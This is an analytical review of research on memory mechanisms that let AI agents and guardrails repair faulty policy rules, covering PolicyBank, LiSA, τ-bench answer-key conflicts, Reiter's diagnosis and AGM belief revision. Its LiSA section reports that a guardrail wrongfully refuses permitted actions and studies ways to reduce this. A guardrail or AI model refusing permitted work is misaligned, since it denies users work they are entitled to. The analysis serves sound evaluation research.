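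Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, measured how far lessons overshoot. After each task, their agent wrote a lesson u, and they compared its scores with and without the lesson on a group of cases C:

Δ_C(u) = (1/|C|) Σ [J(Θ ⊕ u, x) − J(Θ, x)],

where the sum runs over the cases x in C, J is the score, Θ is the original agent and Θ ⊕ u is the same agent with the lesson in its memory. One group consisted of tasks where the lesson ought to help. Another contained boundary cases, which look similar but to which the lesson doesn't apply. For an insurance lesson, an insured customer who has lost a job would belong to the first group, and a customer without insurance to the second.

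Many lessons raised scores in the first group but lowered them on the boundary cases. Broad lessons did more damage than specific ones, both on the boundary cases and on tasks the agent could already solve. Tang and colleagues also found that some harmful lessons contained a valid rule with too wide a scope, and that narrowing the scope could reduce the harm while keeping the benefit. The reviewer tried to narrow the insurance entry in the same way, but only after the agent had made a mistake with a customer.

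Their own system runs these tests before it stores a lesson. Each candidate consists of a precondition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a way of checking it. The system applies the candidate temporarily and tries it on three sets of cases: tasks it should improve, counterexamples designed to expose an overly broad rule, and tasks the agent already solves. It keeps the lesson only if

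Ĝ ≥ η, P̂_fail ≤ δ and D̂_reg ≤ β,

where Ĝ is the average gain on the first set, P̂_fail is the share of counterexamples on which the lesson fails, and D̂_reg is the average loss on tasks already solved. The developer chooses the limits η, δ and β. If a lesson helps but fails in a part of its scope that the system can separate from the rest, the system narrows the precondition once and tests it again. Tang and colleagues report that only 3.6% of the updates that passed this test were harmful.

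However, the counterexamples need correct answers. A program can invent a customer who wants to cancel because of a birthday, but deciding whether the agent should agree requires knowing the policy. This method can therefore catch a correction that goes too far only where someone has already decided how the policy treats borderline cases.

### LiSA: broad rules with local exceptions

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich et al., 2026) learns rules for a guardrail, a model that decides whether to allow or refuse what an AI system is about to do. A guardrail usually comes with a general notion of harm, but the right decision may depend on an organisation's own rules or local privacy norms. The guardrail's mistakes therefore include many policy gaps, although LiSA does not try to separate them from cases where the guardrail misjudged the situation. LiSA learns from user reports, each containing the case and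 the correct decision, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

LiSA periodically updates its memory by having a language model turn newly reported mistakes into at most three broad rules, then merging rules with similar meanings. One broad rule, for example, allows people in confidential roles to share general or public information. LiSA then groups similar past cases and looks for groups in which the decisions differ. A single broad rule must be wrong for some cases in such a group, so LiSA adds local rules that describe how the cases with different decisions differ.

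One mixed group concerned telling others that a friend had attended a public lecture. The cases in which sharing was appropriate tended to involve public lectures and interfaith dialogue, and the others tended to involve fringe groups with radical beliefs. LiSA wrote a local rule for each decision that listed these differences. When a similar case arrives, the guardrail has access to the rules on both sides and the number of past cases for and against each, and decides which fits better.

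Kim and colleagues give an upper limit on what this refinement can achieve. Suppose a broad rule covers a set of cases z, and η(z) is the share of them that the guardrail should refuse. Local rules can then reduce the overall error rate by at most

Pr(z) × min{η(z), 1 − η(z)}.

If a rule covers 10% of all cases and the guardrail should refuse 30% of those, local rules can gain at most 3 percentage points. They gain nothing where every case has the same correct decision.

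The other safeguard holds back broad rules that have little evidence behind them. LiSA counts the cases that support a rule, s, and those that contradict it, c. It starts from the assumption that every level of accuracy is equally likely and updates this to a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. The rule's confidence is the 5th percentile of that distribution, the level that its accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. By default the guardrail sees the rule only if its confidence is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the confidence works out as

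0.05^(1/(s+1)),

which is 0.22 after one supporting case, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five. A rule therefore needs five supporting cases to come into use, or about seven if one case contradicts it.

This test is weaker than it appears because LiSA counts every report from the same day as initial support for a new rule if the report's correct decision matches the one the rule recommends, whatever the report is about. After a day with six wrongful refusals and no wrongful approvals, every new rule that recommends approval starts with six supporting cases and takes effect immediately.

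Kim and colleagues tested LiSA in simulated deployments on two privacy benchmarks and one on harmful requests to agents. The guardrail judged 50 or 60 cases a day for five to ten days and received corrections only for its mistakes. The scores below are macro-F1 scores for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on separate test cases after the last day. They reflect both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, and the maximum is 1. The last column shows the results when the researchers reversed 20% of the corrections at random.

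| Method | All corrections accurate | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail without memory | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |
| LiSA without the confidence test | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA without local rules | 0.931 | – |

When the corrections were accurate, the local rules accounted for nearly all of LiSA's lead over ReasoningBank, which stored only broad lessons in this experiment. The experiment used a reduced version of ReasoningBank because the guardrail had no successful trajectories to learn from. The confidence test made little difference to the average until some corrections were wrong. LiSA without the test then did slightly worse than Synapse, which retrieves individual cases and so does not turn one false report into a general rule. The quality of the rules also depended on the model that wrote them. When Flash-Lite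 wrote them instead of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, LiSA's score with accurate corrections fell to 0.915.

LiSA also keeps the old reports and searches the whole collection for mixed groups at each update, so a new case can limit an earlier rule without erasing the evidence for it. In the insurance example, the change of plans and the birthday could fall into the same group with opposite decisions, and a local rule would have to state what distinguishes them. If the only real difference was that one customer had insurance, the comparison might reveal it.

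Requiring more evidence can delay a useful rule, though. If only Task 44 supported the broader insurance rule, its confidence would be 0.22, and LiSA would not yet apply it. This would prevent the rule from causing a wrongful cancellation in Task 47, but the agent would also keep refusing the customers in the three sister tasks. Even with those failures added as evidence, the rule would have four supporting cases and fall just short of the threshold.

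## Is finding the faulty rule a deduction?

In a deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. An agent that deduced the right rule from true premises could not overshoot the way PolicyBank did with its insurance entry. Yet Choi and colleagues call resolving a policy gap "deductive", in contrast to skill acquisition. Their reason is that a pass or fail alone cannot identify the incorrect clause, which is an odd argument for the label. When the evidence fits an error in any of several clauses, choosing one goes beyond what the evidence implies, and the choice is a deduction only if further premises are added.

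### What the failure proves

GPT-5 withheld the $50 certificate from Noah Muller and scored 0. Anyone who expected a score of 1 relied on five premises:

1. **Clause:** the certificate clause expresses what the airline wants.
2. **Reading:** "if the customer wants to change or cancel" means "only if".
3. **Facts:** Muller's flight was late, he qualifies for compensation, and he has not asked to change or cancel the booking.
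4. **Execution:** the agent did what the rules, read this way, require.
5. **Label:** the answer key records what the airline wants.

The clause, the reading and the facts together imply that the airline does not want Muller to have a certificate. If the agent executed the rules correctly, it left the database as the airline wants it. If the label is also right, that database matches the answer key and the score is 1. But the score was 0, so:

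(Clause ∧ Reading ∧ Facts ∧ Execution ∧ Label) → score of 1

The score is not 1.

Therefore at least one of the five premises is false.

This deduction is valid, but it doesn't identify which assumption is wrong. Choi and colleagues reject the clause. The reading is wrong under the lenient interpretation that Cao describes. Cuadron and colleagues reject the label, as does τ³-bench. An engineer who sees only the score might suspect the execution. The facts seem least likely to be wrong, since the database lists Muller as a gold member and his booking as insured.

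Philosophers of science know this as the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. A hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction counts against the whole combination. In the 19th century, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated with Newton's law of gravitation. They kept the law, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, some astronomers again proposed an unknown planet, but there was none and the law was at fault. In both cases, astronomers could not deduce from the failed prediction alone which assumption was wrong.

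Some of the premises can be checked separately. A trajectory shows whether the agent looked up the right booking and applied the clause, which is good evidence about execution. If a developer reports that the certificate was due, the contradiction no longer depends on execution, because the clause, the reading and the facts together forbid the payment that the label requires. Once the facts are secure, the remaining possible sources of error are the clause, the reading and the label.

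### Diagnosis from first principles

Engineers have the same problem with faulty machines. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, worked out a general method for finding which parts of a system could account for a wrong output. It starts from a system description SD, a finite set of components, and an observation OBS. The description says how each component c behaves unless it is abnormal, written AB(c). Something is wrong if

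SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c is a component}

is inconsistent, which means that the observation contradicts the assumption that every component works.

A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would remove the contradiction, meaning that no smaller part of the set would do. Reiter finds the diagnoses using conflict sets, which are sets of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. He proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one component with every conflict set, called minimal hitting sets.

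Suppose the conflict sets are {C1, C2} and {C2, C3}. The set {C2} hits both, so a fault in C2 alone would explain both conflicts. The set {C1, C3} also hits both, and neither C1 nor C3 would be enough alone. The set {C1, C2} is not a diagnosis, because C2 is enough without C1. The diagnoses are therefore {C2} and {C1, C3}.

The certificate case has this structure, because Muller never asks for compensation, so the $50 in the answer key breaks two rules. Take the facts as given, and let

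- C1 be the delay rule, under which a customer who keeps the booking gets no certificate,
- C2 be the answer key, and
- C3 be the ban on unprompted offers.

The key contradicts both the delay rule and the ban. If the key is right, both rules are wrong. Otherwise, both can stand. Correcting only the delay rule still leaves the ban in conflict with the key, unless a complaint counts as a request for compensation.

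Choi and colleagues describe only the delay rule as faulty, but their instructions to PolicyBank's reviewer cover both rules. The instructions contain the hint about "if user wants to X" and an example entry in which the agent is to offer a remedy for a service problem without waiting for a request. A reviewer with the hint and the entry in its prompt has most of the {C1, C3} repair before it sees Muller's conversation.

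### Which diagnosis is more likely?

Reiter notes that people usually prefer a diagnosis with a single fault, because they expect components to fail independently. If the two rules and the answer key each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the odds are 19 to 1 that only the key is wrong rather than both rules.

However, Choi and colleagues find the same conflict with the delay rule in Tasks 27 and 38. If the error is in the answer keys, three of them are wrong, and on the same assumptions two wrong rules are 19 times as likely as three wrong keys. It is doubtful that the errors are independent here too, because an annotator who misunderstood the clause once would probably misunderstand it every time, so three wrong keys could come from one mistake. The ranking of the two explanations therefore depends on how people write policies and answer keys, and neither the policy nor the failed task contains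 that information.

More observations can help if the diagnoses predict different results. Reiter discusses a device in which three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, each multiply 3 by 2. One adder, A1, adds the results of M1 and M2, and another, A2, adds those of M2 and M3. Both adders should show 12, but A1 shows 10. There are four diagnoses: {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. Measuring the output of M1 separates the two single faults, because it is 4 if M1 is faulty and 6 if A1 is.

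The sister tasks cannot separate the diagnoses of the certificate case in this way, because Choi and colleagues wrote the answer keys for these tasks on the assumption that the original key was right. An agent that passes them has learned what they believe about the airline. Asking the airline would be a better measurement, but the airline does not exist.

A measurement can also rule out every current diagnosis. If M2's output turns out to be 5, all four are wrong, and four new ones, each with three faulty components, replace them. In classical deduction, by contrast, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Reasoning in which new information can remove conclusions is called nonmonotonic, and Reiter shows that diagnosis is nonmonotonic. A reviewer that blames a clause after one task may therefore have good reason to clear it after the next.

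### When the culprit does follow

In the workflow that Choi and colleagues have in mind, a trusted developer tests the agent before deployment. If the developer's verdict can be taken as correct, the faulty rules do follow by deduction. C2 drops out, the conflict sets shrink to {C1} and {C3}, and the only remaining diagnosis is {C1, C3}. Reiter proves more generally that, for any diagnosis, if all the components outside it work properly, then every component inside it is faulty.

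This is the best case for calling the process deductive, but even a trusted answer key doesn't determine which rule to change. C1 rests on both the certificate clause and the policy's ban on compensation for unlisted reasons. Either removing the condition from the clause or weakening the ban would let Muller have his $50. But only a weaker ban could let the agent offer anything to a customer who complains about a lost bag.

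The method also needs a complete list of components before it starts. Reiter acknowledges this limit in connection with circuits, where a fault can lie in a stray connection between two wires that appears nowhere in the list. If nobody lists the answer key as a suspect, a clause will always take the blame. (The search procedure that Reiter published had a flaw of its own. As Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson (1989) showed in a later correction, it can miss some diagnoses. His theorem about hitting sets is unaffected.)

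### Choosing what to give up

Diagnosis asks which assumption failed. The theory of belief revision asks what an agent should believe afterwards. Its standard version dates from 1985 and is known as AGM after its authors, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that already contains everything that follows from them. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, describe its three operations:

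- **Expansion**, K + φ, adds a sentence φ and removes nothing. If φ contradicts K, the result is inconsistent.
- **Contraction**, K ÷ φ, removes φ and as much else as necessary, so that φ no longer follows. It does not add the opposite of φ.
- **Revision**, K * φ, adds φ and removes whatever conflicts with it.

A reviewer who stops believing that the certificate depends on a change to the booking, but forms no view on what the right condition is, has performed a contraction. If the reviewer also concludes that the certificate does not depend on such a change, this is a revision. Revising by φ means first giving up the belief that φ is false, which is a contraction, and then adding φ, which is an expansion.

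The guiding principle is minimal change, which means keeping as many old beliefs as possible. AGM formalizes this principle in eight postulates for revision and eight for contraction. The revision postulates require, among other things, that the revised set contain the new sentence and that it be consistent if the new sentence is. If the new sentence contradicts nothing in K, revision is the same as expansion.

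These postulates still leave a choice. As Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, explains, they mark out a range of acceptable revisions, and selecting one requires something from outside the logic. A common choice is a ranking of possible worlds by plausibility. The agent revises by the formula

[K * φ] = min([φ], ≤),

where [φ] is the set of worlds in which φ is true and ≤ is the ranking. In words, the agent looks only at worlds where the new information holds, picks the most plausible of them, and believes whatever is true in all of those.

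For the certificate, let a world specify whether the delay rule, the ban on unprompted offers, and the answer key are each right, which gives eight worlds. The learner first believes all three are right, then discovers that the key contains a payment that both rules forbid. Five worlds are compatible with this discovery, four in which the key is wrong and one in which the key is right and both rules are wrong.

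Dalal's method, a well-known ranking, orders worlds by how many answers differ from the original beliefs. The world in which only the key is wrong differs in one answer and the world in which both rules are wrong differs in two, so following this method means giving up the answer key. A developer who had checked the key carefully might instead rank every world with a wrong key last, and would then give up both rules. Both revisions satisfy all the AGM postulates.

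Almeida and Casals point out that the theory offers little guidance on where such a ranking should come from. In PolicyBank, people supply the ranking. The developer's feedback takes precedence over the policy text, and the reviewer is instructed to be suspicious of clauses that link independent conditions.

The postulates also put few constraints on how one revision should affect the next. Aravanis recounts Kevin Kelly's result that strict forms of minimal change can limit what a learner can learn and even lead to "inductive amnesia". The reviewer runs a similar risk when it revises the insurance entry, because it doesn't see the trajectories behind earlier revisions. Other work that Aravanis cites found that two revision methods can eventually reach the truth in every solvable case under suitable assumptions, but that minimal revision in general cannot. So whether the policy gap vanishes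 in the long run depends on how the agent revises as well as on the feedback it gets.

### Policy repair in access control

Choi and colleagues take their version of the problem from access control, where a policy update means refining a formal policy after it has produced wrong decisions. They report that even checking whether such a change is safe is computationally intractable, and that experts usually inspect and edit the rules by hand.

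Checking can take a lot of computation because a decision that depends on n yes-or-no conditions has 2^n possible situations, and in the worst case a comparison of two policies has to cover all of them. Twenty conditions give about a million situations, and 40 give about a trillion. Some questions are harder still. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1976 that, in a general model of access control, no algorithm can always determine whether a sequence of permitted changes could give somebody a right they should not have.

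The theories of diagnosis and belief revision have similar results. Reiter's diagnostic method tests sets of sentences for consistency. No procedure can do this for every set of sentences in first-order logic, though it is feasible for many practical systems, such as digital circuits. Almeida and Casals say that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, and they consider exact implementation infeasible for large applications.

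These results concern how much computation deduction takes once somebody has written the rules in a formal language. They do not explain why the certificate case is hard, because its contradiction takes only a few lines to derive. Even a computer with unlimited time would have no logical grounds for deciding that the clause, rather than the answer key, is wrong.

### Where the deduction stops

Resolving a policy gap involves four steps, which call for different kinds of inference:

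| Step | In the certificate case | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a contradiction | The rules forbid a payment that the answer key contains | Deduction |
| Choose the culprit | Blame the delay clause and not the key | Abduction |
| Fix the scope of the repair | Decide which other customers the new rule covers | Induction |
| Apply the repaired rule | Send $50 to the next customer who meets the condition | Deduction |

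Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. Choi and colleagues reason this way when they argue that a delay inconveniences customers equally whether or not they keep the booking. The argument is plausible because a sensible airline would have little reason to treat the two groups differently. But an airline might want to pay only customers whose plans the delay has ruined, and a request to change or cancel would be a rough sign of that. Both hypotheses are consistent with the text of the policy.

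Induction generalises from known cases to new ones. Suppose three features could matter for a delayed flight: whether the customer is eligible, changes the booking, and asks for compensation. That makes eight kinds of customer. A rule permits or denies the certificate for each kind, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Muller's case settles the answer for one kind and leaves 128 rules. One of them gives the certificate to everyone with a delayed flight, and another gives it only to customers who match Muller on all three features. To choose between them, the reviewer has to assume something beyond the case, such as that most of the old clause was right. The insurance entry went wrong at this step.

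Skill acquisition involves less deduction than policy-gap resolution. A procedure that works in seven attempts out of ten does not contradict one that works in eight, so a learner finds the better one by comparing results. With a policy gap, a single trusted case can contradict the existing rules, and a corrected rule decides new cases without further trials. But whether the correction is right depends on which rule the learner treats as faulty and how widely the repair applies. Those steps become deductive only if somebody supplies the missing premises, as a developer does by explaining that compensation should not depend on a wish to change the booking.

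### Can language models carry out the revision?

Even where deduction is enough, a language model has to perform it reliably. An early test was Belief-R, a dataset that Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, based on a psychological experiment from 1989. The model first receives two premises: if a student has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. It then receives a third premise, of one of two types:

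- "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library." This suggests a further requirement, so the model should now answer that she may or may not study late.
- "If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library." This is just another reason to study, so the conclusion should stand.

Both sentences have the form "if r, then q". In classical logic, neither affects the original conclusion, since the first two premises still imply it. The expected answers rest on common knowledge about libraries, which leads people to read the first sentence as "only if". An agent must make the same kind of judgement about the certificate clause, where a wish to change the booking could be a requirement for an offer or just the usual occasion for one.

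Wilie and colleagues had five people label each question and kept the roughly 65% on which at least four agreed. This left 1,074 questions in which the model should update its conclusion and 670 in which it should not. They tested about 30 models and averaged the accuracy on the two groups of questions. Most of the smaller models scored almost 0% on the questions that called for an update, even though they could draw the original conclusion. The larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, averaged at most about 50%, which a model could also get by always answering "may or may not". Models that did well on one group tended to do badly on the other, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning hardly helped.

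These models are now more than two years old. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) studied the reverse operation, in which a premise is removed. Its simplest task has one rule, which is to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. After the model answers "B", the next message withdraws B's priority and repeats the question. The correct answer is still B, but now because B has the highest score. In other versions a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

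The experiment covered ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Park and colleagues also adapted three older datasets: bAbI, which involves keeping track of changing situations, and FOLIO and ProofWriter, which involve logical inference. In one condition the models answered directly, and in the other they gave a brief reason first. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay: direct | Answer should stay: with reasons | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: with reasons |
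|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate selection | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

On the selection task, the models answered every question correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they abandoned a correct answer more than half the time when they answered directly. In some of the written reasons, the model mistakenly treated the candidate who had lost priority as eliminated and compared only the other two. Larger models were not consistently better at keeping the correct answer. In direct answers, Qwen3-14B kept it in 17.1% of cases, compared with 29.2% for the smaller Qwen3-4B and 91.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

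Telling the models to review the remaining evidence improved direct accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points in cases where the answer should stay the same. When Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned five models on examples from a dataset, accuracy on such cases in that dataset rose by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points. But training on candidate selection alone raised it by only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three datasets, so the models may have learned the pattern of each task rather than a general way to re-examine evidence.

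*DeltaLogic* (2026), which makes small edits to the premises of logic problems, reports that some small models keep outdated answers, while others become uncertain or occasionally change an answer that was still right. All these results come from models that are either old or much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the error rates may not apply to a system like PolicyBank, whose reviewer is Gemini 3 Pro. In the study by Park and colleagues, the models also knew exactly which premise to drop, so the study did not test whether they could identify it themselves.

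The mistake they found would matter for policy repair, because many decisions have more than one justification. Muller, for example, would still qualify for compensation as a gold member if his insurance record turned out to be wrong. A refusal can also have more than one reason. If a regular member flies economy without insurance and keeps a delayed booking, the original policy denies a certificate both because the customer is ineligible and because the booking wasn't changed. Correcting the delay clause removes only the second reason, so the agent should still refuse. A model that drops a conclusion when one of its justifications fails would send the $50. The three sister tasks of Task 2 would not expose this error, since the correct outcome in all three is a certificate.

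## How can a benchmark separate a wrong rule from poor execution?

GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored 0 in all four attempts at Noah Muller's task. GPT-5 withheld the certificate because he had not changed or cancelled his booking. Kimi never reached that decision. Cao reports that three of its runs ended in repeated tool errors and the fourth ended for lack of data. Correcting the certificate clause might have helped GPT-5 but would not have helped Kimi.

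One way to tell such failures apart is to read the logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a check of τ-bench's airline tasks in which a language model receives the transcript of a failed run, the policy and the answer key, and attributes the failure to the agent or the benchmark. The verdict depends on how that model interprets the disputed clause. Choi and colleagues instead ran an experiment comparing an agent's score under the original policy with its score when it also had the corrected rule. In principle, any improvement is due to the rule, and any remaining errors have another cause.

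### Building the extended τ-bench

Public audits of τ-bench had already found tasks whose answer keys contradict the policy. Choi and colleagues used these contradictions as test material instead of fixing them. They ran four models (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and looked at the original tasks that all four kept failing. They compared the policy with the answer key, both by hand and with help from a language model, and selected the tasks where following the policy's text leads to the wrong result. They left out the benchmark's telecom domain, where the leading agents already pass about 98% of tasks.

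The search produced four gaps, which affect ten original tasks. Choi and colleagues call these the parent tasks, and they wrote three sister tasks for each:

| Faulty rule | Domain | Parent tasks | Sister tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate for a delay requires a change or cancellation | Airline | 2, 27, 38 | 9 |
| A customer cannot switch to another airport in the same city | Airline | 29 | 3 |
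| Insurance covers only health and weather | Airline | 7, 39, 44 | 9 |
| A customer cannot exchange an item for an identical one | Retail | 18, 91, 107 | 9 |

A search among failed tasks can find a policy gap only if some task involves it and the models fail that task. Cao read the same airline policy clause by clause and catalogued 15 ambiguous points, only five of which clearly affected a current task. Those five affected seven airline tasks, only three of which (2, 27 and 29) are also parents here. Cao was looking for clauses with several defensible readings, while Choi and colleagues were looking for answer keys that the policy text rules out.

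Other models sometimes pass the parent tasks too. In Cao's runs, Mistral Large 3 passed the airport task in three of four attempts and Kimi in two.

### One task family

These are the four tasks in Muller's family:

| Task | What the customer does | Certificate in the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (parent) | Complains about a delay while booking another flight; if asked, claims there were three passengers instead of one | $50 |
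| 2-1 (simplified) | Complains about one particular delay and turns down any change or cancellation | $50 |
| 2-2 (different instance) | Is another customer, a silver member with three passengers, who also keeps the booking | $150 |
| 2-3 (complex variant) | Keeps the booking, doesn't know the reservation number and gives the wrong passenger count | $50 |

The simplified task removes the second booking, so little besides the rule can go wrong. The different instance tests whether the agent has learned a rule or just an answer, because an agent that remembers only "send $50" will send the wrong amount. The complex variant tests whether the agent still applies the correction when it has other problems to solve.

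Some simplified tasks are so similar to the original tasks that an agent could pass them from memory. Task 29-1, for instance, has the same customer, reservation and answer key as Task 29. Passing the different instances is better evidence that the agent has learned a rule. In Task 29-2, another customer wants to change the airport of origin instead of the destination. In Task 7-2, a customer who has lost a job wants to cancel and doesn't know that the booking is insured, so the agent has to find this out itself.

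### The order of the tasks

The agent works through the original tasks in random order. Each original task is followed immediately by its sister tasks, to show whether a correction learned from the original carries over. Choi and colleagues used five random orders, with four attempts at every task in each order. Gemini 3 Pro played the customer throughout.

The agent can learn a rule from scratch only in the first family for each gap. If it learns the certificate rule from Task 2, it already has the rule when it reaches Task 27. Each order therefore contains three first encounters in the airline domain and one in retail. The reviewer also updates the memory between sister tasks, so a pass on the complex variant can reflect feedback on the simplified version and the different instance as well as on the parent.

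### Results

The table gives the results on the sister tasks, with pass^1 before the slash and pass^4 after it:

| Memory | Gemini 3 Pro, airline | Claude Opus 4.5, airline | Gemini 3 Pro, retail | Claude Opus 4.5, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.30 / 0.09 | 0.31 / 0.00 | 0.47 / 0.22 |
| Synapse | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.33 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.11 | 0.27 / 0.14 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.10 | 0.39 / 0.11 | 0.30 / 0.10 |
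| ReasoningBank | 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.16 | 0.64 / 0.24 | 0.45 / 0.28 |
| PolicyBank | 0.74 / 0.48 | 0.72 / 0.40 | 0.83 / 0.55 | 0.78 / 0.67 |

On the original tasks, the differences in pass^1 are much smaller:

| Memory | Gemini 3 Pro, airline | Claude Opus 4.5, airline | Gemini 3 Pro, retail | Claude Opus 4.5, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Synapse | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
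| Agent Workflow Memory | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| PolicyBank | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

PolicyBank has the highest score on the sister tasks for both models in both domains. On the original tasks, ReasoningBank equals it in the airline domain and is slightly ahead in retail. A memory that helps with ordinary tasks may therefore not be good at correcting rules, which supports the idea that the two sets of tasks measure different abilities. With Claude in retail, the two mechanisms that learn only from successes lowered the sister-task score from 0.47 to 0.27 and 0.30. This would be expected if they reinforced the faulty rule, although they raised Gemini's score slightly.

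ReasoningBank had one advantage in the comparison with PolicyBank, because it searched its memory after every customer message, while PolicyBank's agent had to decide when to search. But PolicyBank's reviewer received written explanations of what the agent should have done, as well as a pass or fail. With only a pass or fail, PolicyBank scored 0.31 on the airline sister tasks, not far above ReasoningBank's 0.23. Choi and colleagues don't mention giving ReasoningBank any explanations, so much of PolicyBank's lead could come from better feedback instead of a better way of storing rules.

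The paper's abstract states that existing memory mechanisms have "near-zero success" on policy gaps. In the table, that is true only of Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory with Gemini in the airline domain. Without any memory, the agents passed between 30% and 47% of attempts in the other three combinations of model and domain. Claude was one of the four models that kept failing the parent tasks, yet it passed 30% of attempts at the airline sister tasks without being told the right rule. So some of the difficulty of the parent tasks probably comes from something other than the rule.

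### Dividing the shortfall

Gemini scored 0.66 on the original airline tasks but only 0.01 on the sister tasks. The rules could have caused this drop, or the sister tasks could simply be harder. To distinguish these explanations, Choi and colleagues included a "human oracle" condition, which supplies the hand-written clarification. With it, Gemini passed 90% of attempts at the sister tasks, so the tasks themselves are not too hard for it.

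Without memory, the agent falls 0.99 short of a perfect score. The clarification divides this shortfall into two parts:

- **Execution:** 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. The agent still fails this share of attempts when it has the right rule.
- **Rule:** 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. This is how much the right rule adds.

PolicyBank raises the score from 0.01 to 0.74, so the share of the rule's part that it recovers is

(0.74 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.73 / 0.89 ≈ 82%.

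This is the "up to 82%" in the abstract. By the same calculation, ReasoningBank recovers 25%. On pass^4, which requires the agent to succeed in all four attempts, the scores are 0.00 without memory, 0.48 with PolicyBank and 0.87 with the clarification, so PolicyBank recovers only 55%. Requiring four successes instead of one lowers the score only slightly with the clarification, but more with PolicyBank's learned rules.

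Choi and colleagues report the oracle condition only for Gemini in the airline domain, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the shortfall due to the wrong rule PolicyBank recovered in the other three combinations. But since no agent can score above 1, the figures in the table imply that it recovered at least 60% for Claude in the airline domain, 75% for Gemini in retail and 58% for Claude in retail.

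The division also depends on which problem one fixes first. Better execution gains nothing while the rule is wrong, so the 0.10 is what it could add once the agent has the right rule.

The agent may not be responsible for all of the 0.10 either. The simulated customer sometimes makes a mistake that rules out success, and a clarification can be wrong. Besides correcting a rule, a clarification draws attention to the relevant clause and tells the agent what to do, such as asking for the customer's reason before cancelling, so some of the 0.89 could come from better execution. One could check this by giving the agent a reminder of the original rule, with the same length and emphasis as the clarification, and seeing whether the score changes.

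### A puzzle in the original tasks

The clarification should also help with the parent tasks, which make up seven of the 50 original airline tasks. Suppose that Gemini never passes them without memory and passes them 90% of the time with the right rule. Its average on the original tasks should then rise by

7 × 0.90 / 50 ≈ 0.13,

from 0.66 to about 0.79. If the agent receives the clarification only after its first failure on each gap, four of the seven parents still come later, and the average should rise by about 0.07. In fact it rose by 0.02, which is equivalent to one task.

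Perhaps most of the parents are still too hard for the agent even when it has the right rule. In Task 7, for example, it must upgrade one reservation, cancel two and work out the total cost of the customer's other flights. Or the agent may have passed more of the parents but failed other tasks, because the looser rules led it to grant requests it should have refused. Separate scores for the parents and the other 43 tasks would show which explanation is right, but Choi and colleagues publish only the average for all 50.

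The figure of 0.68 is also odd because, with the clarification, the score on the original tasks is the same for pass^1, pass^2, pass^3 and pass^4. Apart from rounding, this means the agent passed each task either every time or never. Without memory, the score falls from 0.66 for pass^1 to 0.58 for pass^4. It is hard to see why correcting three rules would make the agent completely consistent on 43 tasks that don't depend on them.

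### Why the complex variants are harder

Choi and colleagues attribute PolicyBank's lower score on the complex variants to poor execution, because the agent given the clarification shows the same drop. If PolicyBank had learned a rule that worked only in simple cases, its score would fall while the score of an agent with the right rule stayed level.

In Task 2-3, that difficulty might arise because the agent has to find a reservation without its number and check the customer's claim about the passengers against the record. If it accepts the claim, it sends $150 instead of $50, which is wrong under both the old rule and the new one.

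The argument is weaker when the complication also involves a rule. In Task 29-3, the customer wants to switch airports and asks whether insurance waives the charge for changing flights, which it does not. An agent that has just learned to read the insurance clause generously might say that it does. The hand-written clarification loosens the same clause, so the agent in the oracle condition could make the same mistake. The shared drop would then come partly from a rule error.

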